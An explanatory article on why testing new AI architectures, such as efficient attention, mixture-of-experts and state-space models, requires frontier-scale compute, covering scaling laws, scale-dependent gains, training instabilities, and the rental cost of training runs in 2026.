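# Compute Concentration and Who Can Test New AI Architectures at Frontier Scale

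## What it means to test an architecture at frontier scale

An AI model's architecture is the set of operations the model performs on its input and the way those operations connect. It is separate from the model's size, its training data, and its training recipe, meaning the settings and schedule of the training process. Nearly all leading language models use some version of one architecture, the transformer. Researchers regularly propose replacements for all or part of it, and they usually try them on small models first. A proposal that works in a small model may not work in one as large as the leading models, and only a few companies own or rent enough computing power to find out directly.

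### The transformer and its alternatives

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. A transformer does this with a stack of layers, each made of an attention part and a feed-forward network. Attention computes three lists of numbers for every token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones to get scores, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. This lets a pronoun late in a paragraph pick up information from a name at the start. The feed-forward network then processes each token on its own.

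Attention over an input of n tokens requires about n²/2 comparisons. A thousand tokens need half a million comparisons, and a hundred thousand tokens need five billion, ten thousand times as many. This quadratic growth matters a great deal for inputs the length of a book, but hardly at all for short ones, where the feed-forward network accounts for most of the arithmetic.

Three families of alternatives are designed to reduce this quadratic growth in compute. Linear attention drops the step that turns scores into weights over individual tokens, which lets the model reorder the multiplications and combine all earlier keys and values into one fixed-size summary, so compute grows in proportion to length. Sparse attention keeps the ordinary comparison but applies it to only some earlier tokens, such as the most recent few thousand (a sliding window) or those that a lightweight selection step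 picks out. State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, read the text in order and update a fixed-size state by a learned rule, without comparing pairs of tokens. "Efficient attention" is a loose name for all of these, and a hybrid model mixes such layers with full-attention layers.

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network with many parallel ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The model can then hold many more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) without doing more arithmetic per token. This design is already mainstream, and the research nonprofit Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, uses it. Diffusion language models start from text with most tokens hidden or scrambled and fill in many positions at once over repeated passes, instead of writing from left to right. They usually still contain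 transformer layers. Recursive reasoning models are very small networks, some with fewer than ten million parameters, that run repeatedly on their own draft answer. Researchers have tried them mainly on puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes.

### How researchers score a test

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a chart based on Epoch AI's database, counts pretraining and fine-tuning together. It doesn't adjust for numerical precision, so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one, although chips typically perform 8-bit operations at least twice as fast.

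Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. The pretraining loss measures how well it does this. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and the loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that word. The pretraining loss is the average of these values over every token in a text the model has not seen. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6, so lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats the two as equivalent measures.

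Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of the company's base models on a sample of the company's own code. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, GPT-4o scored 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the November 2026 flagship, scored 0.761. The typical (geometric mean) probability assigned to the correct next token therefore rose from about 40% to about 47%. That looks small for more than two years of work by one of the richest laboratories in the field, and it explains why people who compare architectures care about differences in the second or third decimal place of the loss.

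Post-training follows pretraining and now includes large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Downstream evaluation scores the finished model on tasks such as solving mathematics problems or repairing software.

A new design's score means little without a baseline, the established model (usually a transformer) that researchers compare it against. Researchers can also compare curves showing how loss falls as training compute grows. These curves are smooth, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to one, commonly L = L₀ + a·C^(−b), where C is the training compute, L₀ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and a and b come from the fit. Epoch AI describes a better method as one that shifts the curve, so that the model reaches the same capability with less compute. The size of the shift is the compute-equivalent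 gain. If a new design trained with 10^25 operations matches a baseline trained with 2 × 10^25, the gain at that point is two, but it may change further along the curve.

### How large the frontier is in late 2026

Frontier scale means the training compute and model size of the strongest systems at a given date, so the threshold changes over time. It is also hard to determine because developers usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Our World in Data estimated in December 2026 that training compute for notable models had grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate was for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations. These estimates are rough. Epoch AI gives an error of threefold in either direction for estimates it calls confident and about thirtyfold for those it calls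 speculative. About half of the notable models, including many of the newest, have no figure.

Anthropic then disclosed, in Kaplan's (2026) *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many of them considerably fewer. The count covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to a clarification on X that backslashN (2026) relays in *backslashN's Shortform*.

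"Most" allows for exceptions, which Anthropic did not list. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, reads the statement as consistent with higher figures for Mythos and Fable, the company's most capable lines, and probably for Opus 5.5. The models under the stated figure would then be the earlier Opus versions, 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0. This is an informed guess, but the disclosure did lead Nesov to lower an estimate of the compute used for the Opus 4 series, from the equivalent of about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to 25,000. The statement also covers only released models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the company has not said how much compute those took. The total for a model that learns partly from a larger model's outputs may also leave out the larger model's compute, and Nesov suspects that Opus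 4.8 learned this way.

A reasonable range for the frontier at the end of 2026 is therefore from somewhat below 10^26 operations to around 10^27. A test at 10^24 operations, which would be very large for a university, would use roughly a hundredth to a thousandth as much compute.

California's AI safety law SB 53 also uses 10^26 to define a frontier model, and Anthropic has proposed a threshold ten times lower since June 2026, as 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports. Kaplan explains the modest totals by saying that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability, so a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 in a single run. But Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all consume it. Outsiders cannot tell how much any new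 architecture contributed, because Anthropic has not published which algorithms it changed or how much each change helped. Epoch AI suspects that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data.

### Four claims that need four tests

When researchers report that a new design beats the transformer, they may mean that it reaches a lower loss for the same training compute, scores better on tasks, costs less to run, or can use longer inputs. A design can do one of these without doing the others.

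Testing a claim about loss requires training the new design and the baseline from scratch on the same data, with the same compute and equally well-tuned recipes, and measuring both on the same unseen text. Loss figures that two companies publish separately can't replace this comparison, because the companies use different test texts. Anthropic's chart has its best public model at 0.237 and OpenAI's has GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.761, but we can't tell from the gap which model is better. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, also differ between model families and affect the score. Even a single company's curve is weak evidence about design. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted OpenAI's data with two straight lines and found that loss fell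 by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards. OpenAI plotted those points against dates, but Raschka would like to see them plotted against training compute. Without that plot, outsiders can't separate the effect of a better method from that of a bigger training run.

Some designs produce a loss that can't be compared directly with an ordinary transformer's. Kaplan says text diffusion can make a model's pretraining loss look worse without harming the finished product, as can smaller changes such as a different schedule for lowering the learning rate at the end of training. A diffusion model fills in positions in a varying order, so its training objective is not the next-token loss that an ordinary transformer uses. Comparing the two fairly takes extra work or a different metric.

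Users care about task scores, which can diverge from pretraining loss. In Kaplan's strongest example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 against o3's 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Three successive Claude Sonnet models, 3.5 to 3.7, had the same loss of 0.279 while their index scores climbed from 130 to 140.5. The extra ability came largely from reinforcement learning. An architecture test that ends with pretraining therefore doesn't show how the design responds to post-training, and a fair comparison of task scores has to give both models the same post-training. The result also depends on the choice of tasks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Anthropic's Fable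 5.1 on the overall index (166 to 164) but lower on software engineering (164 to 167).

Running costs are the easiest of the four to measure badly. Counting operations is not enough, because a design with fewer operations can still run slowly if it moves a lot of data between memory and processor or uses the chip's parallel units poorly. The useful figures are time, memory and money per token on real hardware, at a stated input length and number of simultaneous users. For many designs, an engineer can measure these without training the model, because a network with random weights runs about as fast as a trained one. Training is needed to show that the cheaper model is as good as the baseline. A model that costs half as much to run but performs like a baseline of half the size is no improvement. A design that only matches the baseline's loss can still be well worth adopting if it costs less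 to run.

Longer inputs raise a similar difficulty, because a model can accept a long text without being able to use all of it. A state-space model can read a million tokens with no growth in memory, but its fixed-size state has to compress everything that came before, and a detail from page 3 may be lost by page 900. Average loss barely reflects this, since most next tokens depend on nearby text. The test has to use tasks whose answers depend on widely separated passages, repeated at increasing lengths, with a full-attention model of similar quality as the baseline at every length where running one is feasible. Finding one planted sentence in a long document is the simplest such task and the least informative. Harder tasks, such as tracing a fault through a large body of code, only separate two designs if both models can solve the short version, which very small models often cannot.

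## Why a small test does not settle how an architecture behaves at scale

Researchers usually quote a compute-equivalent gain as a single number, such as "a twofold improvement", which is accurate only if the gain is the same for small and very large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), an MIT study that the group has since revised, instead treats the gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method reaches some loss with compute C, the new method reaches the same loss with compute C/f(C), so a value of f(C) below one means that the new method needs more compute.

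On a log-log chart of excess loss (the loss above the floor) against compute, a constant f, the factor by which the old method needs more compute to match the new one, gives two parallel lines, and one test at any size measures the gap between them. If the lines have different slopes, a test measures the gap only at the compute where it was run. If both methods follow the usual scaling law with the same floor, and the exponent is b₁ for the old method and b₂ for the new one, f(C) is proportional to C^(1 − b₁/b₂), where C is the old method's compute. The new method's advantage therefore grows with compute if its exponent is larger and shrinks if its exponent is smaller. If the old method stops improving, f is undefined beyond that point, because no amount of compute would let the old method catch up.

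### Transformers against LSTMs

LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) were a leading design for language models before the transformer. They read a text one token at a time and carry a fixed-size memory forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and single-layer LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, and searched for the best learning rate separately for each family. They subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from each loss and fitted a power law to the best runs. The exponent was 0.093 for the transformers and 0.067 for the LSTMs.

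LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extending the fitted lines to the compute levels of 2017, the year the transformer appeared, gives a ratio of about 77. The fitted ratio grows roughly as compute to the power 0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

Most later changes to the transformer gave much smaller gains. Gundlach and colleagues tested activation functions, position encodings, normalization, learning-rate schedules and optimizers, and most gave less than a twofold gain. The gains also overlapped. In a small model, multiplying the separate gains of all the changes between the LSTM and a modern transformer predicts a factor of 21.7, but together the changes gave 7.9. A "retro" transformer, without four of the changes made after 2017, had an exponent of 0.089. Gundlach and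 colleagues consider that close enough to 0.093 to call the later gains independent of scale, which is reasonable for the range they tested. But a difference of 0.004, if it is real and persists, would roughly double f between 10^17 and 10^25 operations.

The larger numbers are uncertain because they are extrapolated from tiny models. An excess loss of 3.4 means a total loss of 5.3, so these models typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 0.5%. To account for progress up to 2023, the group extended its trend lines to 1.3 × 10^22 operations and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM, with 352-fold coming from the move to an early transformer. When the group changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Epoch AI criticised an earlier version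 of the study for drawing conclusions about 10^23 operations from LSTM runs below 10^17, and pointed out that the effect of scale might itself change with scale.

The comparison also depends on one LSTM baseline. Two-layer LSTMs did worse than single-layer ones at every size tested, but few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. I put the most weight on the measured growth from 7.9 to 29, which is good evidence that f can change with compute. The figure of 77 is a plausible extrapolation, and the figures for much larger runs are very uncertain.

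Gundlach and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts models and instead took a fixed twofold gain for them from the literature. That figure is probably too low because later measurements show the gain growing with compute, according to *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. The most thorough of these measurements comes from the Chinese company Ant Group. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models with budgets of up to 3 × 10^20 operations and fitted a formula for the gain over a dense transformer, which has no experts. The formula predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations. They then trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, and a dense model with 6.1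 billion parameters, on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with less than a seventh of the compute.

Here small runs did predict a large one, but only across a thirtyfold increase in compute, and Ant Group had first worked out how the best learning rate and batch size change with the budget. Estimates from different groups disagree widely. Forethought cites another study that estimates a gain of 20 at a budget of 10^20 operations, where Ant Group's figure would be well below seven. Gains can also shrink with scale. Forethought's example is filtering the training data, which one study found helped at small budgets but not at large ones.

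### A better design that loses every small test

A small difference in how fast two designs improve with compute can reverse their ranking as compute grows. In an invented example, design A has an excess loss of x^(−0.10) and design B has an excess loss of 1.05·x^(−0.11), where x is the training compute divided by 10^20 operations. Design B is 5% worse at 10^20 operations but improves slightly faster.

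| Training compute | Excess loss of A | Excess loss of B | Compute A needs to match B, as a multiple of B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.585 | 1.743 | 0.39 |
| 10^20 | 1.000 | 1.050 | 0.61 |
| 10^22 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.97 |
| 10^24 | 0.398 | 0.381 | 1.5 |
| 10^25 | 0.316 | 0.296 | 1.9 |

The curves cross where x^0.01 equals 1.05, at about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. By 10^25 operations, a company that chose A would need about 1.9 times as much compute to match B.

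A group whose runs range from 10^18 to 10^20 operations finds B worse at every scale, by 10% at the bottom of the range and 5% at the top. The only sign of B's later advantage is that the ratio between the two curves changes by 4.7% (a factor of 100^0.01) over a hundredfold increase in compute. A very careful group might detect this, but ordinary tuning errors can easily be as large. If the learning rate drifts from its best value as the models grow, the fitted slope changes even though the architecture has not.

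Published exponents for the transformer vary by more than the 0.01 that separates A from B. Gundlach and colleagues got 0.093 and report that an earlier study with the same tokenizer and similar data got values from 0.092 to 0.106. The error can also go the other way, so a design that seems to be catching up in small runs may never catch up. A group that compares the two designs at only one size learns nothing about their slopes.

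### Ten architecture families in 2022

The ranking of real architectures has changed with scale. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained over 100 models at Google from ten architecture families, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, using the same code, text, tokenizer and number of training steps. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because few of its architectures are still in contention and its models were encoder-decoders, which process a whole input before writing an output.

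The Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the ordinary transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47). At the largest size it had a higher loss (1.55 against 1.49), despite using slightly more arithmetic per pass. Performer, an early form of linear attention, did worse than the ordinary transformer at every size, and the gap widened as the models grew. Between the "base" and "large" sizes, its pretraining measure improved by 2.7%, compared with 8.4% for the ordinary transformer. The ordinary transformer had the steepest fitted slope of pretraining performance against compute, although some rivals beat it at particular sizes. Tay and colleagues therefore advised caution about using a design that drastically changes attention in an expensive run.

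Some differences between architectures also did not show up in pretraining loss. The largest Funnel Transformer, a design that shortens the input as it passes through the layers, and a mid-sized ordinary transformer both had a loss of 1.61. After fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the Funnel Transformer scored 79.8 and the ordinary transformer 86.4.

The study's results could have misled readers most about mixture-of-experts models. Tay and colleagues tested one such family, Switch, which had one of the flattest slopes. Its loss rose from 1.56 to 1.62 between the second-largest model and the largest, which had almost 30 billion parameters. They wrote in a footnote that they had scaled the largest model poorly and that readers should not take it as representative. Even a large test can therefore give the wrong impression of an architecture if the model is scaled poorly,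 and a company that had seen only this curve might have dropped a design that its competitors went on to use.

### A wrong exponent fitted on small runs

Developers also use scaling laws to decide how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that the best model size grows as C^0.88, where C is training compute. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated C^0.5 and trained a model, Chinchilla, to test it. With ten times the compute, the best model would be about 7.6 times as large and trained on only 1.3 times as much text under Kaplan's estimate, while under Hoffmann's both would grow roughly 3.2 times. Chinchilla outperformed larger models that had used a similar amount of compute.

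Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) worked out where the difference came from in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They trained models of 5 to 901 million parameters in over 900 runs. They first copied the main features of Kaplan's setup and got exponents of 0.84 to 0.86, close to the original, then corrected one thing at a time.

Kaplan's team left the model's last layer out of the compute count, which understated compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. Correcting this lowered the exponent to about 0.70. The warmup, an opening phase in which the learning rate rises gradually, had a fixed length, so some small models used up their compute before it ended. Matching the warmup to model size lowered the exponent to about 0.60. The batch size (the amount of text per training step) was also fixed, so the smallest models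 trained for only a few hundred steps. Tuning the batch size, learning rate and one optimizer setting for each model size gave an exponent of 0.50 to 0.52. Hoffmann's team had instead suspected the schedule for lowering the learning rate, but correcting that alone moved the exponent only from about 0.60 to 0.57.

All three mistakes hurt the smallest models most, which tilted the fitted line. Tests of a new architecture face the same danger, since researchers often train it with a recipe that suits the transformer at one particular size. But once the recipe was corrected, Porian and colleagues got the right exponent from runs of at most about 2.6 × 10^19 operations, so the mistakes do not prove that only large runs can be trusted.

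The compute wasted by following Kaplan's rule was itself hard to see at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this waste using the adjusted exponent of 0.73 that Kaplan's team also published and treating Hoffmann's formula as the truth. Their formula gives a waste factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 operations and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22, and it would give more than 40 at 10^25 if anyone had followed the rule that far. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, suggests that the small waste at small scale is one reason the correction took two years, along with the expense of the large runs needed to expose the error. The essay acknowledges that its writer has no experience training language models, but the calculation supports the first reason.

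The shape of a scaling law can also depend on what researchers count as compute. Kaplan's team reported that loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.057, while the Chinchilla results imply 0.155 to 0.178. According to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Kaplan's form fits better if the count excludes the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, and Chinchilla's fits better if the count includes everything. The choice matters more for very small models because embeddings make up much of them and little of large ones.

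The replacement, the Chinchilla formula, has problems too. It adds a term that shrinks as the model grows to one that shrinks as the training data grows, and assumes that the two do not interact. *Skaling*, a study from Meta by Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), found that they do interact and added one exponent to the formula to account for this. The study fitted both versions to small runs and used them to predict the loss of three larger runs, at about 10^22 operations. The Chinchilla formula was off by 5.2% on average and the modified version by 0.7%. When both were fitted only to the runs that used the least compute, the errors were 14.6% and 1.2%.

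On a second set of runs, trained by another group, the two formulas predicted the farthest points about equally well when fitted to the full range of small runs. But at frontier scale, the Chinchilla formula and the corrected one give optimal ratios of training tokens to parameters that differ by a factor of 100. A 5% error in the loss is as large as design B's entire disadvantage at 10^20. Some of that error would cancel in a comparison, because the formula's predictions would be off in similar ways for both designs, but not necessarily all of it.

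### Failures that appear only in large or long runs

Some designs train normally in small models but become unstable in large ones. Scaling laws describe training runs that work, so a smooth curve through the small runs does not predict this failure. The usual symptom is a loss spike, a sudden jump in the loss during training. The run may recover within a few steps, or it may diverge, meaning the loss stays high and the developer has to go back to an earlier saved copy or start again.

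Attention can become unstable as a model grows. If the scores that compare queries with keys grow too large, nearly all of the weight goes to a single token and training fails. Researchers ran into this problem with a vision model of 22 billion parameters. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reproduced the failure in small models by using unusually high learning rates, and the remedies that worked at scale also worked in the small models. Small experiments can therefore reproduce some large-scale failures, but it helps a great deal if someone has already seen the failure in a large model and knows what to reproduce.

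A flaw that is harmless in a shallow model can become serious in a deep one. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running signal that passes through the whole network. A design called hyper-connections replaces this signal with several parallel ones, which learned matrices mix at every layer. *mHC* (2025) reports that when the Chinese company DeepSeek tried this design in a model of 27 billion parameters, the loss surged at around step 12,000. DeepSeek traced the problem to the combined effect of the matrices, which at its peak amplified the signal about 3,000 times. In a stable network, that factor would stay near one. DeepSeek's remedy was to constrain the matrices. Such a flaw can go unnoticed in a shallow model because amplification compounds with depth. If each layer amplifies a signal by 10%, the signal is about 3 times larger after 12 layers and about 300 times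 larger after 60.

Whether a training run diverges can also depend on chance. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) describes four runs that differed only in their random seed, two of which diverged. The researchers then repeated each experiment with 20 seeds and counted how many runs diverged. No model diverged on clean text, but when they mixed in noise, larger models diverged more often than smaller ones. They stopped every run at 20,000 steps, so they would have missed any divergence that takes longer to develop.

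*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes "time-bomb" spikes that appear only after prolonged training, even in designs that largely avoid early ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers a group of open models with up to 375 billion parameters, counts the spikes in every pretraining run. In its 32-billion-parameter model, only 52% of the spikes fell in the first 40% of training, so a trial stopped at that point to save money would have missed nearly half. In an earlier model of similar design, the vast majority fell in that period.

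Researchers outside the biggest companies found that one new design trained normally at 1.2 billion parameters but diverged at 3 billion. The Chinese company MiniMax discovered a weakness in efficient attention only after scaling it up.

### Who can measure the gain again

Companies with frontier-scale compute can avoid many of these errors by repeating the comparison each time they train a larger model. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) is about how this point affects the debate over whether AI systems that do AI research could improve themselves very quickly without additional chips. Compute would stay roughly constant in that scenario, so past progress that depended on growing compute would not carry over. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, accepts this objection but thinks its effect is small.

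Davidson uses invented numbers to show how a company probably measures its own progress. Suppose a company trains its best model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and its next one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. It uses the scaling curve of its 2025 methods to estimate how much compute they would need to match the new model, say 10^26 operations. Dividing 10^26 by 3 × 10^25 gives a gain of about 3.3. Part of this gain comes from the larger budget, so Davidson suggests also training a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5. The two answers are fairly close because compute grew only threefold between measurements.

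A company that measures design B's advantage over design A at 10^25 operations and then trains at 3 × 10^25 would misjudge that advantage by only about 12%. A group that measures at 10^20 and extrapolates to 10^25 would be wrong by a factor of more than three and would pick the wrong design. The measured gain also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if mixture-of-experts transformers have a fixed twofold gain over dense transformers, a series of ever-larger ones appears to improve by 63% a year against an LSTM but not at all against a dense transformer. Frequently comparing new methods with the previous year's avoids most of this illusion.

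Davidson acknowledges guessing about company practice and asks companies to publish the figures that would settle the question. The argument also covers only methods that a company has already adopted, which leaves a gap for new architectures. A company with many ideas to try has to screen them in small runs, so it would reject design B at 10^20 and never measure it at 10^25. Re-measuring corrects the estimated size of known gains but does not bring back ideas the company discarded. Gundlach and colleagues raise the same possibility when they write that some algorithms may do worse at small scale and better at large scale. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team goes further and concludes from a literature review that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

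A company with a lot of compute can more easily find methods that work better at scale. Forethought points out that the advantage of such a method becomes more obvious as compute grows, so even a clumsy version beats a well-tuned rival. If the transformer had never been invented, a badly built one in 2026 would easily outperform an LSTM. A university group looking for the same advantage at 10^18 operations has to tune both designs almost perfectly to see it at all. Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), with Davidson and James Tillman, raises the same difficulty for automated AI researchers with small experiment budgets.

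A small developer also can't assume that a gain measured at a large company applies to its own models. A method that reduces compute fourfold at 10^25 operations might save almost nothing at 10^21. Gundlach and colleagues think algorithmic progress has favoured developers with large budgets in this way, and that smaller ones have seen gains closer to those from better hardware.

A group limited to small runs can fit slopes over as wide a range of compute as its resources allow, tune both designs at every size, and report the uncertainty in the slopes. This is much better than comparing the designs at one size, and Ant Group's prediction shows that it can work over a thirtyfold range. For design B, though, it would probably not show a clear difference from A. A group whose largest run uses 10^20 operations would need about 130 times as much compute to reach the point where B matches A, and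 around 10,000 times as much to reach the point where A requires 1.5 times B's compute.

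## What a test at scale costs

The hypothetical designs A and B perform equally well at about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, one training run of that size costs about $29,000, and one at 10^24 operations, where A needs 1.5 times as much compute as B, costs about $2.2 million. A comparison that could show which design is better takes many runs, and the largest of them need more chips at once than most research groups can rent.

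### The price of one training run

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI analysis, convert operations into dollars with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3600) × price per GPU-hour

Peak FLOP per second is the chip's theoretical maximum speed. Utilization is the fraction of that speed a training run achieves, which is far below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The factor of 3600 converts seconds to hours.

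Denain and Wu use the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips. Its peak is 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second at 16-bit precision. At a utilization of 0.25, one chip performs about 8.9 × 10^17 operations an hour. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^18 operations cost about $2.25.

Training a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10^20 operations. This assumes roughly six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. One chip would need about 186 hours, which would cost about $370. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $22 million, and one of 10^26 costs about $225 million.

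These figures could be off by a factor of two or more. Denain and Wu use utilizations from 0.15 to 0.35 and prices from $1.50 to $3.00. A 10^25 run costs $12 million at the favourable ends of both ranges and $56 million at the unfavourable ends. Reinforcement learning costs more per operation because the model spends most of that stage generating text, which uses the chips less efficiently. For this stage, the analysis assumes a utilization of 0.05 to 0.20 in its main text and 0.01 to 0.10 in its appendix. At 0.10, each operation costs two and a half times as much as in the example above.

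The formula's estimate for DeepSeek-V3 is close to the reported figure. The model uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens with 8-bit arithmetic, according to *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025). That takes about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. At the H800's 8-bit peak of 1.513 × 10^15 operations per second, the formula gives 2.4 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on the better H100 and performed about the same or worse. At the same hourly price, that run would have cost about $62 million. The paper also notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers.

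### Newer chips and current rents

Nvidia lists its newer B200 at about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, 2.3 times the speed of the H800. At equal utilization, a run is therefore cheaper on B200s only if they rent for less than 2.3 times the price of H800s. Rental prices moved enough during 2026 to change which chip was cheaper for a run.

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the H100's rental price falling from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. The same index had the B200 at $3.68 in April 2026, which made the newer chip much better value. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) reports that by early December 2026 the B200 had risen to $8.92 according to the index provider Ornn, from $6.38 three months earlier, and to $6.62 according to SemiAnalysis, from $5.52. The H100's price moved less. EconoTimes' *H100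 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October, compared with a median advertised price of $3.53.

| Chip and hourly price | 1.2-billion-parameter model | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 at $2.00 | $370 | $22 million | $225 million |
| H100 at $2.74 (October 2026) | $510 | $31 million | $308 million |
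| B200 at $3.68 (April 2026) | $300 | $18 million | $182 million |
| B200 at $6.62 (December 2026) | $540 | $33 million | $327 million |
| B200 at $8.92 (December 2026) | $730 | $44 million | $440 million |

Every row assumes a utilization of 0.25. Denain and Wu chose a low range partly because of the H800's slow memory and links, so the other chips would probably achieve higher utilization. At 0.35, the H100 run of 10^25 operations costs $22 million instead of $31 million. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, as DeepSeek did, lowers the cost further if the reduced precision doesn't harm the model.

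It isn't clear where chip rents will go from here. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, describes them rising through the year while the price of AI output fell. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in the autumn, but an Ornn manager quoted by Сизов saw only a small, one-time dip.

A small group may also be unable to rent chips for only as long as it needs them. In spring 2026, half of the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for 64 H100s or H200s had sold out completely, according to its article *The Great GPU Shortage*. Most large providers wanted contracts of at least a year, and the price of a one-year H100 contract had risen from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March. At that price, 64 chips cost $1.3 million for a year and deliver about 5 × 10^23 operations if the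 group can keep them busy throughout. A run of 10^25 operations would take those 64 chips 20 years, compared with 47 days on 10,000 chips.

### Why one run is not a test

Suppose a group trains a new design once at 10^24 operations and gets a lower loss than a published transformer. The improvement could come from the design, better data, a training recipe that happened to work well, or chance. To show that the design is responsible, the group needs a like-for-like baseline, a recipe search for both designs, and runs at several sizes with several random seeds.

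The recipe search is expensive because settings interact. Porian and colleagues tuned three settings, and trying four values of each in every combination takes 64 runs. At 10^20 operations per run, that costs about $14,000 per design, and at 10^24 it costs about $144 million. Nobody would search that way at 10^24, so developers tune small models and extrapolate the best settings upward. This puts a new design at a disadvantage, because researchers already know how the transformer's best settings change with size.

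Two runs that differ only in their seeds, which set the random starting values and data order, end with slightly different losses. A gap between two designs means little if it is smaller than this noise floor. This example assumes that seeds move the excess loss by about 0.5% (one standard deviation). At 10^22 operations, designs A and B differ by only 0.3%, and a group would need around 25 runs of each, costing about $1.1 million in total, to see that gap with reasonable confidence. At 10^24 operations, the gap is 4.4%, and one run of each would show it, for $4.5 million. Repeating small runs can replace a larger run only if the effect also appears at the smaller scale.

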